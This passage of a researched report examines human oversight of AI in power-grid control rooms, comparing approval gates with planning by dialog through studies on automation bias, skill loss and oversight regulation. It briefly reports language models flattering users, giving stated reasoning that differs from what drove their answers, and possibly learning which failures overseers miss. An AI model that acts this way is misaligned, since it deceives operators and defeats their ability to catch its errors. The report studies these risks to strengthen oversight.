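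The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' caseload. If the AI was the cause, experienced specialists lost part of an important skill within months, even though they still did the examinations themselves and the AI only pointed things out on the screen. A grid operator who stops searching for remedies would give up much more of the task.

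In a 2026 experiment at the AI company Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied how AI assistance affects learning rather than forgetting. They had 52 programmers work with a programming library new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain concepts did comparatively well, while those who repeatedly asked it to fix their errors did poorly, even though they exchanged many messages with it. The groups were small and people chose how to use the assistant, so more skilled programmers may have asked better questions. But the pattern fits the suspicion that a dialog protects skill only if the operator does some of the thinking.

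Control rooms lack comparable measurements, and it remains uncertain whether planning by dialog preserves an operator's skill. One can at least work out what each way of working gives the operator a chance to practice:

| Skill | At an approval gate | In dialog | Working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that trouble is coming | Rarely, since the AI raises the request | Sometimes, if the operator starts the dialog | Yes |
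| Thinking of a remedy | Only after a rejection | In part, when the operator supplies steps | Yes |
| Judging what a remedy will do | If the operator checks | Yes, when comparing plans | Yes |
| Working without the AI under time pressure | No | No | Yes, if time is short |

By this reasoning, dialog should preserve more skill than a gate but can't replace manual practice. The last row matters most for taking over. Operators would have their longest dialogs when planning the next day, with hours available, but after a sudden failure they may have only a few minutes to act and no AI to help.

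The Idaho study gives some support for rehearsing failures. Participants had trained until they could run the plant for ten minutes without a shutdown, but they kept improving at handling faults. The average time out of range after a pump fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day of the experiment to 8.1 on the fourth. Because they faced faults in all four arrangements, the improvement doesn't show how much of this practice has to be manual.

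Marot and colleagues' advice to keep solving some problems by hand is easiest to follow in day-ahead planning, when operators have time for a manual search that they wouldn't have at 14:06. They could write down their own remedy before looking at the AI's, then compare the two in the simulator. To prepare for emergencies, they would need simulator sessions in which the AI fails partway through a problem, ideally without an alarm. New operators probably need more of both kinds of practice because they don't have years of experience doing the work manually.

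## Does the operator notice when the AI's plan is wrong?

When the AI crashes at 14:06, the operator at least knows that something has failed, but a wrong proposal gives no such signal. It appears in the usual format with the usual simulation and may have passed every automatic check, so a switching action that would endanger the repair crew looks just like a safe one.

An operator at an approval gate has to catch the AI's mistake by checking a finished plan, while one who plans by dialog may also notice it as the plan takes shape. A 1994 experiment on flight planning comes closest to comparing the two.

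### Three ways to plan a flight

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. Each of them used one of three versions of a planning tool:

- With the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
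- With the constraint version, they could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- With the automatic version, they had all of these tools, but the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

The automatic version resembles an approval gate, except that pilots could also make their own routes. Sketching and stating constraints are both ways to shape a plan through dialog, so the experiment can also show whether it matters which one a person uses.

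In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked the route, and all 30 pilots decided to pass north of it. The computer's route stayed close to the storm. Nine of the ten pilots with the constraint version took it, as did nine of the ten with the automatic version, but only two of the ten who sketched routes did. Six sketchers chose a route farther north. Four sketchers drew routes on both sides of the storm before deciding, which none of the other 20 pilots did.

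Layton and colleagues considered all of these routes reasonable. They traced the difference to one navigation point, where the sketchers had to choose between turning towards the destination and continuing past the storm. To choose, the sketchers zoomed in on the map and saw how close the shorter leg came to the predicted storm, which led them to consider that the forecast might be wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished route that already included this choice, saw on a map of the whole country that it avoided the storm, and accepted it.

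The researchers had expected automatic suggestions to make people think less about uncertain forecasts, but they didn't foresee this happening in Case 1. They admit that they overlooked the uncertainty, just as the pilots did.

Sketching had drawbacks too. In Case 2, pilots could pass a storm on either side, but there were tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three sketchers had never looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots with the other versions, 19 went north. A grid operator who builds a remedy by hand could similarly overlook a better one that a search would have found.

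### When the computer suggested a bad route

The researchers designed Case 3 so that the computer would suggest a poor route. Thunderstorms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio, some too tall to fly over. The computer treated the forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms. A western route was better because the gap might have closed before the aircraft got there.

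| | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out clearly different routes, such as east and west | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Chose the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The pilots who received the suggestion explored the most, but they also chose the poor route most often. Several of them worked out the western route, saw that it would meet moderate turbulence near the end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then accepted the computer's suggestion without considering what would happen if the forecast was wrong, so they held the western route to a stricter standard than the suggested one. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

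*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* (Smith, McCoy and colleagues) reports that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan (four compared with one). If the design made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 30 percent of the time. The differences in Case 1 are much less likely to be due to chance, but the computer's route in that case was acceptable.

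*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) later added results from 27 airline dispatchers. It concludes that a recommendation shown early affects how people assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions, and that a poor recommendation can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

These results complicate the case for dialog. The pilots with the constraint version told the computer what they wanted, but in Case 1 they explored no more than those who received a suggestion automatically, and in Case 3 they explored the least of all. Stating constraints doesn't by itself make people examine a plan. They may examine it more if they build part of it, because they then have to make some of the decisions they wouldn't see in a finished plan. In the intraday pattern designed for TenneT, the operator builds part of the plan by choosing the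 layout of one substation before the AI searches for the next. An operator who only types "relieve this line without using station B" is closer to the pilots who stated constraints.

Operators who build part of the plan themselves can also miss its flaws. The sketcher who chose the eastern route picked one navigation point at a time and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another sketcher flew around the entire storm system and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route required. Layton and colleagues therefore reject the simple rule that designers should automate less to keep people involved. They would rather have the computer search for good plans while still making the person look at the important data.

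### Checking without seeing

Olson and Sarter studied consent under more pressure than in Case 3, where the pilots had time to explore. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict. Either the instructions included incompatible goals, or the instructions were fine but the aircraft's automation was about to carry them out inappropriately.

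The pilots missed conflicts most often when they were short of time. They were particularly poor at noticing faulty execution, especially when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to weak feedback from the automation and to the pilots struggling to predict what it would do.

According to Olson, pilots in automated cockpits tend to check the displays that would confirm what they expect. In some aircraft, for instance, changing the landing runway also deletes all the altitude restrictions for the approach. Pilots often miss the deletion because they have no reason to look for it.

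An approval gate on a power grid could have the same weakness. Suppose an operator expects the AI to relieve a line by opening a coupler, but the proposal also changes a transformer setting elsewhere. If the operator checked only the coupler and the line, they would find both in order and approve the transformer change without noticing it. The prompt should list every change and highlight those the operator is unlikely to expect.

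Operators may miss an error even when they look in the right place. Olson cites a simulator study in which almost a quarter of the pilots who opened the page that showed an error still missed it. The page was cluttered with numbers that looked alike.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded which readings people opened before they accepted a diagnosis. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. Three groups of 14 had software that diagnosed faults. In one of these, the software also carried out the repair if the student confirmed it, so these students worked with an approval gate. They warned the students that the software could be wrong.

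After 18 correct diagnoses, the software gave a wrong one. In the approval-gate group, 36 percent of the students accepted it, compared with 43 and 50 percent in the two groups that had to do more of the work themselves. The difference was not significant. Of the 14 students who worked without the software, 13 found the correct diagnosis.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to detect the mistake. The students who caught it slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it continued at their usual pace.

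In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted a wrong diagnosis, five of them after opening all the necessary readings. Four of those five couldn't correctly recall the readings. Three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, although the actual flow was much lower.

A control room log can't establish whether an operator examined a proposal. Even if it records that they opened the simulation and spent ten seconds on it, they may not have noticed an overloaded line.

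### A thousand proposals

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are wrong, and the approver catches 40 percent of the wrong ones but also refuses 2 percent of the sound ones. Most students in Manzey's experiments did better than 40 percent, but they had far fewer proposals to check.

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong proposals | 6 | 4 |
| 990 sound proposals | about 970 | about 20 |

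The gate reduces the number of wrong actions from 10 to 6, but it also blocks about five sound actions for each wrong one it stops. Leaving aside the operator's time, this is worthwhile if a wrong action does more than five times as much harm as a needless refusal. At two minutes per review, as in the earlier queue example, the operator would spend about 33 hours on the 1,000 proposals, or more than eight hours for each error caught.

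If the AI improves and only one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, the same approver will catch it 40 percent of the time but will still refuse about 20 sound proposals, so only about one refusal in fifty will be right. An operator who learns this from experience will probably refuse less often.

This would even be rational. Let $p$ be the share of proposals that are wrong, $H$ the harm from approving a wrong one and $C$ the cost of refusing a sound one. When the operator notices a warning sign $E$, refusing is the better choice if

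$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{wrong})}{P(E \mid \text{sound})} > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C}{H}.$$

The left side is how many times as common the sign is with wrong proposals as with sound ones. Suppose that approving a wrong proposal is 50 times as bad as refusing a sound one. The right side is then about 2 if 1 percent of proposals are wrong, as with the older AI, and about 20 if 0.1 percent are wrong, as with the better one. An odd voltage reading that is three times as common with wrong proposals would justify refusing the older AI's proposal but not the better one's, unless the operator could find out more before the deadline. Even a careful operator would therefore let through a larger share of the better AI's errors.

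Developers can remove many obvious mistakes by improving the AI or adding automatic checks. The errors that remain may also be harder to recognize, because they are more likely to depend on something the simulation leaves out, like the repair crew.

Operators also get less practice at spotting errors. At 24 proposals an hour, an AI that is wrong 1 percent of the time will make a wrong proposal about every four hours. At 0.1 percent, it will make one about every 42 hours, and an operator who catches 40 percent of them will notice one only about every 13 eight-hour shifts.

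Manzey and colleagues' second experiment suggests that seeing the software fail makes people less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis later. Of the students who had never seen it fail, 20 percent accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 5 percent of those who had seen one failure at the beginning. Among students who worked for the longer period, those who had seen a failure still checked 97 percent of the necessary readings, even though their trust in the software had partly recovered. The others checked 92 percent.

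The same experiment does not support the idea that people become less careful after a longer run of correct answers. Some students saw 5 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and others saw 20, and the difference had no significant effect. Among students who had not encountered an earlier failure, the error rate was higher after 5 correct diagnoses than after 20. However, 20 correct answers in one session are not much like months of nearly perfect service. The more practical lesson is that operators should encounter wrong proposals during training. A company could also plant a few in ordinary work to measure how many operators catch.

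The grid can be safer even when the operator catches a smaller share of the AI's errors. If the operator catches none of the better AI's errors, at most one wrong action in 1,000 takes effect, compared with six for the older AI with a gate. If the errors are equally harmful, improving the AI helps more than the gate did. The gate is still valuable if any of the remaining errors could cause a blackout, but the operator will then be looking for a very rare event.

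### Approval fatigue and its consequences

Software agents have made approval fatigue, the habit of approving by reflex, familiar to many more people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study in which experienced programmers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Much of the paper's other evidence on approval fatigue comes from users' own accounts, such as complaints about having to "babysit" an agent's output.

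Some of this probably carries over to control rooms. A grid operator could treat a successful simulation the way those programmers treated a passed test, although neither covers everything that could go wrong. But grid operators are trained to look for threats to the system and are responsible for the consequences, whereas programmers often approve small, reversible steps and want the agent to finish the job. An operator who approves four plans a day is also likely to tire less than someone who clicks "allow" every few minutes.

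Experts don't always accept an AI's suggestions. According to Aerospace America, dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32 percent of the suggestions from an AI routing tool in a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. The tool suggested improvements while they were planning a route, so a dispatcher who declined still had a plan. Refusing is harder for a grid operator who has no other remedy and only a few minutes to act. We also can't tell from the acceptance rate whether the dispatchers accepted the right suggestions.

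Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents not only tires users but also wears down the abilities it requires. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps. They also lose the skill they need to judge the work when they hand it over, which is Bainbridge's irony.

The argument fits the decline in skills among doctors who used AI for colonoscopies. It doesn't explain the flight-planning results, because those pilots used the tool for only a few hours and had lost no skill. The order in which they saw information was enough to produce those results. Decline also isn't inevitable, since the students who experienced one failure became better overseers.

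Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make the AI worse. Developers often train models on human feedback and may treat an approval as evidence that an output was good. If tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, training will favor such plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever users approve plans they haven't judged carefully. The researchers also worry that an agent might learn which failures its users tend to miss.

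The example of the 1,000 proposals shows how poor such training data could be. The approver accepts about 976 plans, including six wrong ones, and refuses 24, of which about 20 are sound. If a developer labeled every approved plan "good" and every refused one "bad", about five out of six "bad" labels would be wrong. The AI would learn to avoid many useful actions while continuing to make some of the mistakes that matter most.

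This loop is a prediction rather than something the researchers observed. A grid company can largely avoid it by judging plans by their performance in simulations and on the real grid, and by having experts review a sample of approvals before anyone uses them for training. Dialog requires the same caution, since an assistant that learns from operators' choices could also learn from careless ones.

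### How a dialog can mislead

An operator who plans by dialog can also become attached to the first option. The pilots in Case 3 could make their own routes with the same tools as everyone else, but several returned to the computer's first suggestion when they found a flaw in the alternative. This resembles anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If the AI opens a dialog with a complete plan, the operator might only adjust details, such as one switching step or a start time, and never ask whether a different substation would be better.

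Language models can also be too agreeable. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which models endorsed users' actions more often than other people did, and users preferred and trusted the more agreeable models. If an operator writes, "I think this overload can wait until three," a readily agreeable model's reply feels like a second opinion but adds no information. A grid assistant should respond by running the simulation and showing when the line is predicted to trip. It can phrase the result politely, but the operator's opinion should not influence the result.

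Fluent explanations cause a similar problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which some users took a smooth style or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. A model's stated reasoning also doesn't always match what produced its answer. The operator reads much more of this text in a dialog than at an approval gate. The assistant for the Greek network takes numbers directly from grid software, which removes one source of error, but a well-written paragraph can still combine correct numbers with a bad argument for the plan.

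The operator may also give the AI a mistaken constraint, even one that sounds cautious, and the AI will then follow it. In Case 3, pilots with the constraint version asked for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation. The computer treated the forecast as certain and gave them the dangerous eastern route, which led to a gap between two storms. When the pilots allowed a little turbulence and precipitation, it gave them the better western route.

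On a power grid, an operator might forbid switching at station B until 16:00 because they think a crew is there, when the crew is at station C. The AI would avoid B, perhaps propose switching at C, and correctly report that the plan meets every constraint. To catch the mistake, the system would have to compare the constraint with another source, such as the maintenance schedule. Restating the constraint for confirmation wouldn't help, because the system has already interpreted it as the operator intended.

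As a general safeguard, the AI can show how much each constraint worsens the plan. It removes the constraints one at a time, searches again, and displays the difference, such as "Without the limit on station B, the line's load would fall from 98 to 84 percent." If the difference is large, the operator has reason to check that the constraint is correct. In Case 3, the pilot had asked for no turbulence at all, and a tool that automatically tried slightly looser limits would have shown the western route. The extra searches take time, so in an emergency the system might test only the constraint that rules out the most plans.

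An operator who has spent twenty minutes shaping a plan may also be a poor judge of it, because it contains their assumptions. If the plan then passes through an approval gate, a different person should approve it where staffing allows. Layton and colleagues similarly suggest that flight crews review routes proposed by dispatchers, and that dispatchers review routes proposed by flight crews.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

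To prevent anchoring on early suggestions, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that users sometimes record their own decision before they see the AI's. This also leaves a record for later comparison. However, they note early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance.

The evidence is mixed on whether exploring a problem first protects people from an AI's poor suggestions. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder report in *Weasel* that a 1997 flight-planning study found less harm from poor suggestions when people did this. They then tested the idea with 18 members of the US Air Force and Army, who had to list what an enemy might do in three scenarios. Their tool, also called Weasel, generates every arrangement of enemy forces that fits the user's assumptions.

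The participants used three procedures. In the first, they made their own list of plans and then chose between it and the list from the tool, Weasel. In the second, they made their own list and could revise it after seeing Weasel's. In the third, they saw Weasel's list first. In one scenario, Weasel's list left out every plan in which the enemy covered all possible approaches.

Hayes and colleagues found no sign that planning first helped people notice the gap. Of the five people they counted as repeating the tool's mistake, four had made their own list first. Two of the three procedures began that way, so we would expect three or four of the five even if the order made no difference. The numbers are too small to show that planning first is useless, and the paper gives the number who repeated the mistake as three in one sentence and five in the next. Three of the five were experts, although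 experts made up less than a third of the participants.

Weasel still improved the lists overall, mainly those by less experienced people, and average quality didn't fall even in the scenario with the gap. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky recommendation like the eastern route. A person can add to a list, but someone who follows a bad route is committed to it.

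For grid operators, time is the main obstacle. In the 14:00 example, a manual search would leave only three minutes to compare the operator's remedy with the AI's. In a shorter version, before the proposal appears, the operator might enter only which equipment is off limits and which area they expect the remedy to be in. This would take seconds and might remind them of the repair crew, but it needs testing. For day-ahead plans, operators have time to work out a complete remedy before seeing the AI's.

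### Showing several options

Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer could show the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south. Pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them, and might then notice uncertainty that a single suggestion would hide. Miller's evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each option, is similar.

The researchers warned that people might fixate on the options shown and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that an option shown was poor. Both concerns have some support. In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version compared different kinds of route, and four still chose badly. The Weasel tool gave people a list of options, and some didn't notice what all the options lacked.

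Options generated by the same software share its weaknesses. If the grid model has the wrong rating for a transformer, thirty strategies based on it may all be wrong in the same way, and their variety will make the set look more complete than it is. GridOptions guards against producing thirty variations of one plan, but not against an error in the data behind all of them. Designers could include an option from a different method or leave an empty row in the table for the operator's own remedy. Operators should also be able to see which assumptions all the options share.

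### Proposals in the operator's own style

People also differ in which sound plans they prefer. In Case 4 of the flight-planning experiment, pilots could pass a storm to the north or south. The southern route took three minutes longer and used about 2 percent more fuel, but the storm was drifting northeast. A third of the pilots went south for safety, and Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to decide who was right.

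An AI could learn each operator's preferences and propose the kind of solution that operator would have chosen. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn studied this in air traffic control under the name "strategic conformance". In a simulation, controllers received advice on how to keep aircraft apart. Some of it was a disguised replay of their own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different solution to the same problem. Controllers accepted the advice more often, and responded faster, when it matched their own style.

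This is useful where operators reject good advice because it isn't what they would have done. It might have raised the 32 percent acceptance rate at Alaska Airlines. Operators can probably also check a familiar kind of plan faster, because they know where it tends to go wrong.

But higher acceptance is only an improvement if the additional approvals are right. Suppose operators refuse 2 percent of sound proposals and catch 40 percent of errors, and matching their style halves both rates. Of the 1,000 proposals, the gate would then block 10 sound ones instead of 20 but let 8 wrong ones through instead of 6. The acceptance rate would rise from 97.6 to 98.8 percent, and the operators would probably be happier with the tool.

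An AI that plans in the operator's own style may also overlook the same things as the operator. An AI that had learned from the pilots in Case 3 to avoid moderate turbulence whatever the consequences would have offered them the eastern route again. As a possible compromise, the AI could present plans in the operator's style, such as by matching the order of steps and the measures displayed first, but still include a good plan of a kind the operator rarely chooses. To test this, researchers would have to give operators some wrong proposals in their own style and count how many they reject.

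## What do the rules require, and what have control rooms adopted?

Most rules on human oversight specify what the person in charge must be able to do or what qualifications they need. An operator can follow every rule and still approve a wrong plan. The rules mostly let the companies that run grids, railways and airspace choose between approval gates, dialog and automation that people only supervise.

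### Five abilities and no fixed design

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to do this must have five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Either design could support all five, for example like this:

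| The overseer must be able to | At an approval gate | In dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The prompt shows what the simulation leaves out, such as repair crews | The screen shows the forecast and constraints behind the plan |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training includes some wrong proposals | The operator names a likely remedy before seeing the AI's |
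| Interpret the output correctly | The prompt lists every change and its purpose | The system shows how two plans differ |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The operator rejects the proposal and has a fallback | The operator edits the plan or drops it |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The operator halts a switching sequence at a safe point | The operator ends the search and keeps the last plan that worked |

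The article mentions a stop button "or a similar procedure" but otherwise leaves providers to work out how to do this. It doesn't require anyone to approve an action beforehand, so an AI that acts by itself under supervision could also comply.

The one exception is for AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The legislators did not require an approval gate like this for power grids.

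The article also has no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch. It requires that people can remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough, since many of the students in Manzey and colleagues' research accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning. A regulator who wanted better evidence could cite the article's first paragraph, which requires that people can oversee the system "effectively".

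Overriding and stopping are also harder on a grid than the wording suggests. The Swiss operators in 2003 couldn't reconnect their line, and stopping the AI at 14:10 won't keep the overloaded line from tripping at 14:20. To reach a "safe state", operators need another remedy ready.

Companies that use high-risk AI have their own duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. A junior operator who needs a supervisor's permission to reject a proposal would probably not qualify.

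### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the high-risk uses of AI. For infrastructure, it covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways and air traffic control are not listed, but AI in those sectors can still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, in which case the requirements come mainly through rail and aviation law.

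The European Commission has drafted guidelines on these categories and consulted on them until 23 June 2026. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that under the draft, a tool counts as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Tools that only inform people or improve efficiency don't count. The government must also have designated the company using the AI as a "critical entity" under a separate directive, so the same software could be high-risk at one company and not at another.

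It is hard to say whether an assistant for grid operators would count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, classes AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. But it does not class a system as high-risk if it predicts an outage and warns the control room so that operators can switch loads in time, partly because the system is only one precaution among several and gives operators more options rather than acting by itself. An assistant that proposes switching actions for an overloaded line resembles both examples.

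If the reasoning about the outage warning also applies to approval gates, a gate could help take an AI system out of the high-risk class, because the AI would no longer act by itself. Article 14 would then not apply, and the company would have no duty under it to make sure that operators understand the proposals, even though the gate would depend on their understanding.

The duties for the systems in Annex III were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The new date for AI built into certain regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

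McCann FitzGerald explain that a system already in use before December 2027 stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make such systems comply. A private grid company that installs an assistant in 2026 and makes no significant design changes could therefore use it for years without having to comply with Article 14.

### Older rules about who may operate

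Other binding rules apply to the operator rather than the AI. NERC's reliability standards require North American grid companies to staff their real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. An AI can't hold one, so a certified person has to be in charge. But this requirement doesn't specify whether that person must approve each action an AI takes.

NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations is advice and doesn't have the force of a standard. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, also describes how companies can use the technology but sets no rules for it. It presents machine learning in real-time operations as decision support that gives operators "insights and recommendations" to help them decide faster.

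US nuclear rules go further. They have long allowed only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls. They have also required anyone operating other equipment that could affect the reactor's power to have a licensed operator's "knowledge and consent". This is close to management by consent, although automatic protection systems may still shut a reactor down without an operator's consent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been revising its rules since a 2025 executive order, so the wording may change.

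The NRC has also reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides to see whether they can cope with AI. In October 2024 it concluded that they were "generally sufficient", though some areas might need clarification. One gap, according to Nuclear Engineering International, is that it is unclear whether operators would still need training on controls that AI had taken over, and whether the AI would need a switch for handing them back. Without that training, an operator could have full authority to take over a task they had never practiced.

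Nuclear regulators in the US, the UK and Canada published joint principles for AI in 2024. The principles include human and organizational factors, according to the paper from the British regulator, ONR (2024). NucNet reports that the regulators think success depends on "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI. They also state that the paper sets no requirements and is not guidance. *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*, from World Nuclear News, reports that existing nuclear standards remain the starting point for now.

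### Advice on industrial control and AI agents

The most specific guidance for control rooms, published by CISA and its partners in December 2025, is expressly voluntary. Its central statement about duty is "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Functional safety here means preventing physical harm to people and property. The sentence doesn't specify whether the responsible person is the operator, the engineer who set the limits or the executive who bought the system, so the agencies advise companies to define these roles before an incident.

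*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* advises more caution with language models than with other AI. It states that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible but false information. A grid assistant could probably still follow this advice if it only turned an operator's sentence into a constraint and ordinary grid software did the search and the checks.

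Several of the recommendations would make either design safer. Companies should agree with vendors on when operators can switch AI features off. They should set performance thresholds below which the process switches back to software without AI, and train staff to check the AI's output against other sensors. They should also know how often the system raises false alarms compared with real ones. At an approval gate, the comparable figures are how often proposals are wrong and how often operators reject good ones.

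In May 2026, many of the same agencies published advice on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is mainly about agents built on language models in ordinary computer systems, but it is also meant for infrastructure companies. It recommends using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A grid operator following this advice would not let such an agent send switching orders.

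The agencies recommend that a human approve high-impact actions before an agent takes them. They also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is needed. Otherwise an agent that misjudged an action as harmless would also skip the check meant to catch the mistake.

The agencies' advice on uncertain situations fits the grid less well. They say agents should stop by default and pass the problem to a person, but that person may not have time to act. They also recommend that a system keep some functions when others fail, which would help more. For example, an assistant that could no longer propose remedies might still show when the line will trip.

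### Levels of AI in aviation

Aviation already has rules for software and staff, and the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, is now writing specifications for AI. Its paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) describes four levels of AI. The examples in the table apply these levels to an air traffic supervisor deciding when to split a busy sector.

| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
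|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyzes information with no link to decisions | Compiles traffic statistics |
| 1 | Helps a person to analyze or decide | Suggests splitting a sector at 15:00 |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight, as part of a team | Splits the sector while the supervisor oversees it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human involvement in real time | Manages the sector plan alone |

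An approval gate seems to belong at Level 1 if a person carries out the approved action, and perhaps at Level 2 if the system does. Dialog could also belong at either level. EASA's 2024 guidance divided Level 2 into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the AI helps the person reach their goal, with a fixed division of tasks. In collaboration, the two pursue a shared goal, communicate about it and can change who does what. The intraday dialog designed for TenneT has some features of collaboration, although the operator still makes every decision.

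EASA calls for a "clear and workable human role" that covers training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. It says that putting a person in the loop is "not enough". It suggests that authorities ask companies whether the role they expect people to play is realistic "in normal and abnormal operations". For an approval gate, this could mean checking whether a controller can review proposals properly during a storm, when many arrive at once.

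EASA also wants the amount of testing to depend on how much people rely on the AI. A tool that an aviation organization uses may need no formal qualification if something or someone else fully and independently verifies its output. This is sensible, but a company might be tempted to count an operator's quick approval as full verification, when the experiments on wrong proposals suggest that it often isn't.

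None of this binds airlines or air traffic control yet. In November 2025, EASA published its proposed specifications to apply the AI Act's requirements to aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace, the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular parts of the industry. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its broader guidance that adds Level 3 and took comments until 12 August.

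### From recommendations to autopilot

Some companies give AI more autonomy than either approval gates or planning by dialog would allow. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, lets an AI tool called the Optimizer buy control energy. Generation and consumption must match from moment to moment, and when they don't, the operator pays power plants or other suppliers to correct the difference. The hard part is predicting the imbalance early and choosing the cheapest way to correct it.

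The Optimizer began with several master's theses, and Swissgrid first introduced it in the control room as a tool that recommended what to activate. According to Steiner in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, operators hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. They also asked why a machine should suddenly be better at something they had done for decades. Use increased after Swissgrid brought in interns to help in the control center. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned the tool into an autopilot.

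The AI now predicts how much control energy the grid will need, then selects and activates the most economical offers. Operators keep an overview of the grid and regularly check the results, so they may notice a bad purchase only after it has happened. That delay is easier to accept for a purchase than for a switching order, because a small purchasing mistake usually just costs money and a later activation can correct the balance.

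Steiner is a communications manager at Swissgrid, and his account includes no figures on costs, errors or how often operators step in. It also doesn't establish how far the operators' doubts about the recommendations were justified. They may have rarely used the tool because it was inconvenient, or because some of its advice was poor. Automating the task removed the inconvenience but would have made any problem with poor advice worse.

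Google took a similar path in cooling its data centers. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, reported that machine learning saved a large amount of cooling energy. Afterward, the AI made recommendations, which operators vetted and carried out. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, then described a system that controlled the cooling directly. The operators had asked for it because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

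The new system chose actions every five minutes, or 288 times a day. At two minutes per review, a person would have needed almost ten hours a day to review them all.

Google replaced the individual reviews with limits that operators had set in advance. The control cycle worked like this:

1. The system collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to an AI in the cloud.
2. The AI predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and discarded those it was not confident about.
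3. It checked the best remaining actions against the operators' safety constraints.
4. The control system at the data center checked the instructions again, against its own constraints, before carrying them out.

Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the cooling would then return to conventional rules. The developers also gave up some savings for safety by keeping the AI within a safe envelope, narrower than the range it could have used. Operators shaped what the AI did by setting the constraints once instead of discussing each plan.

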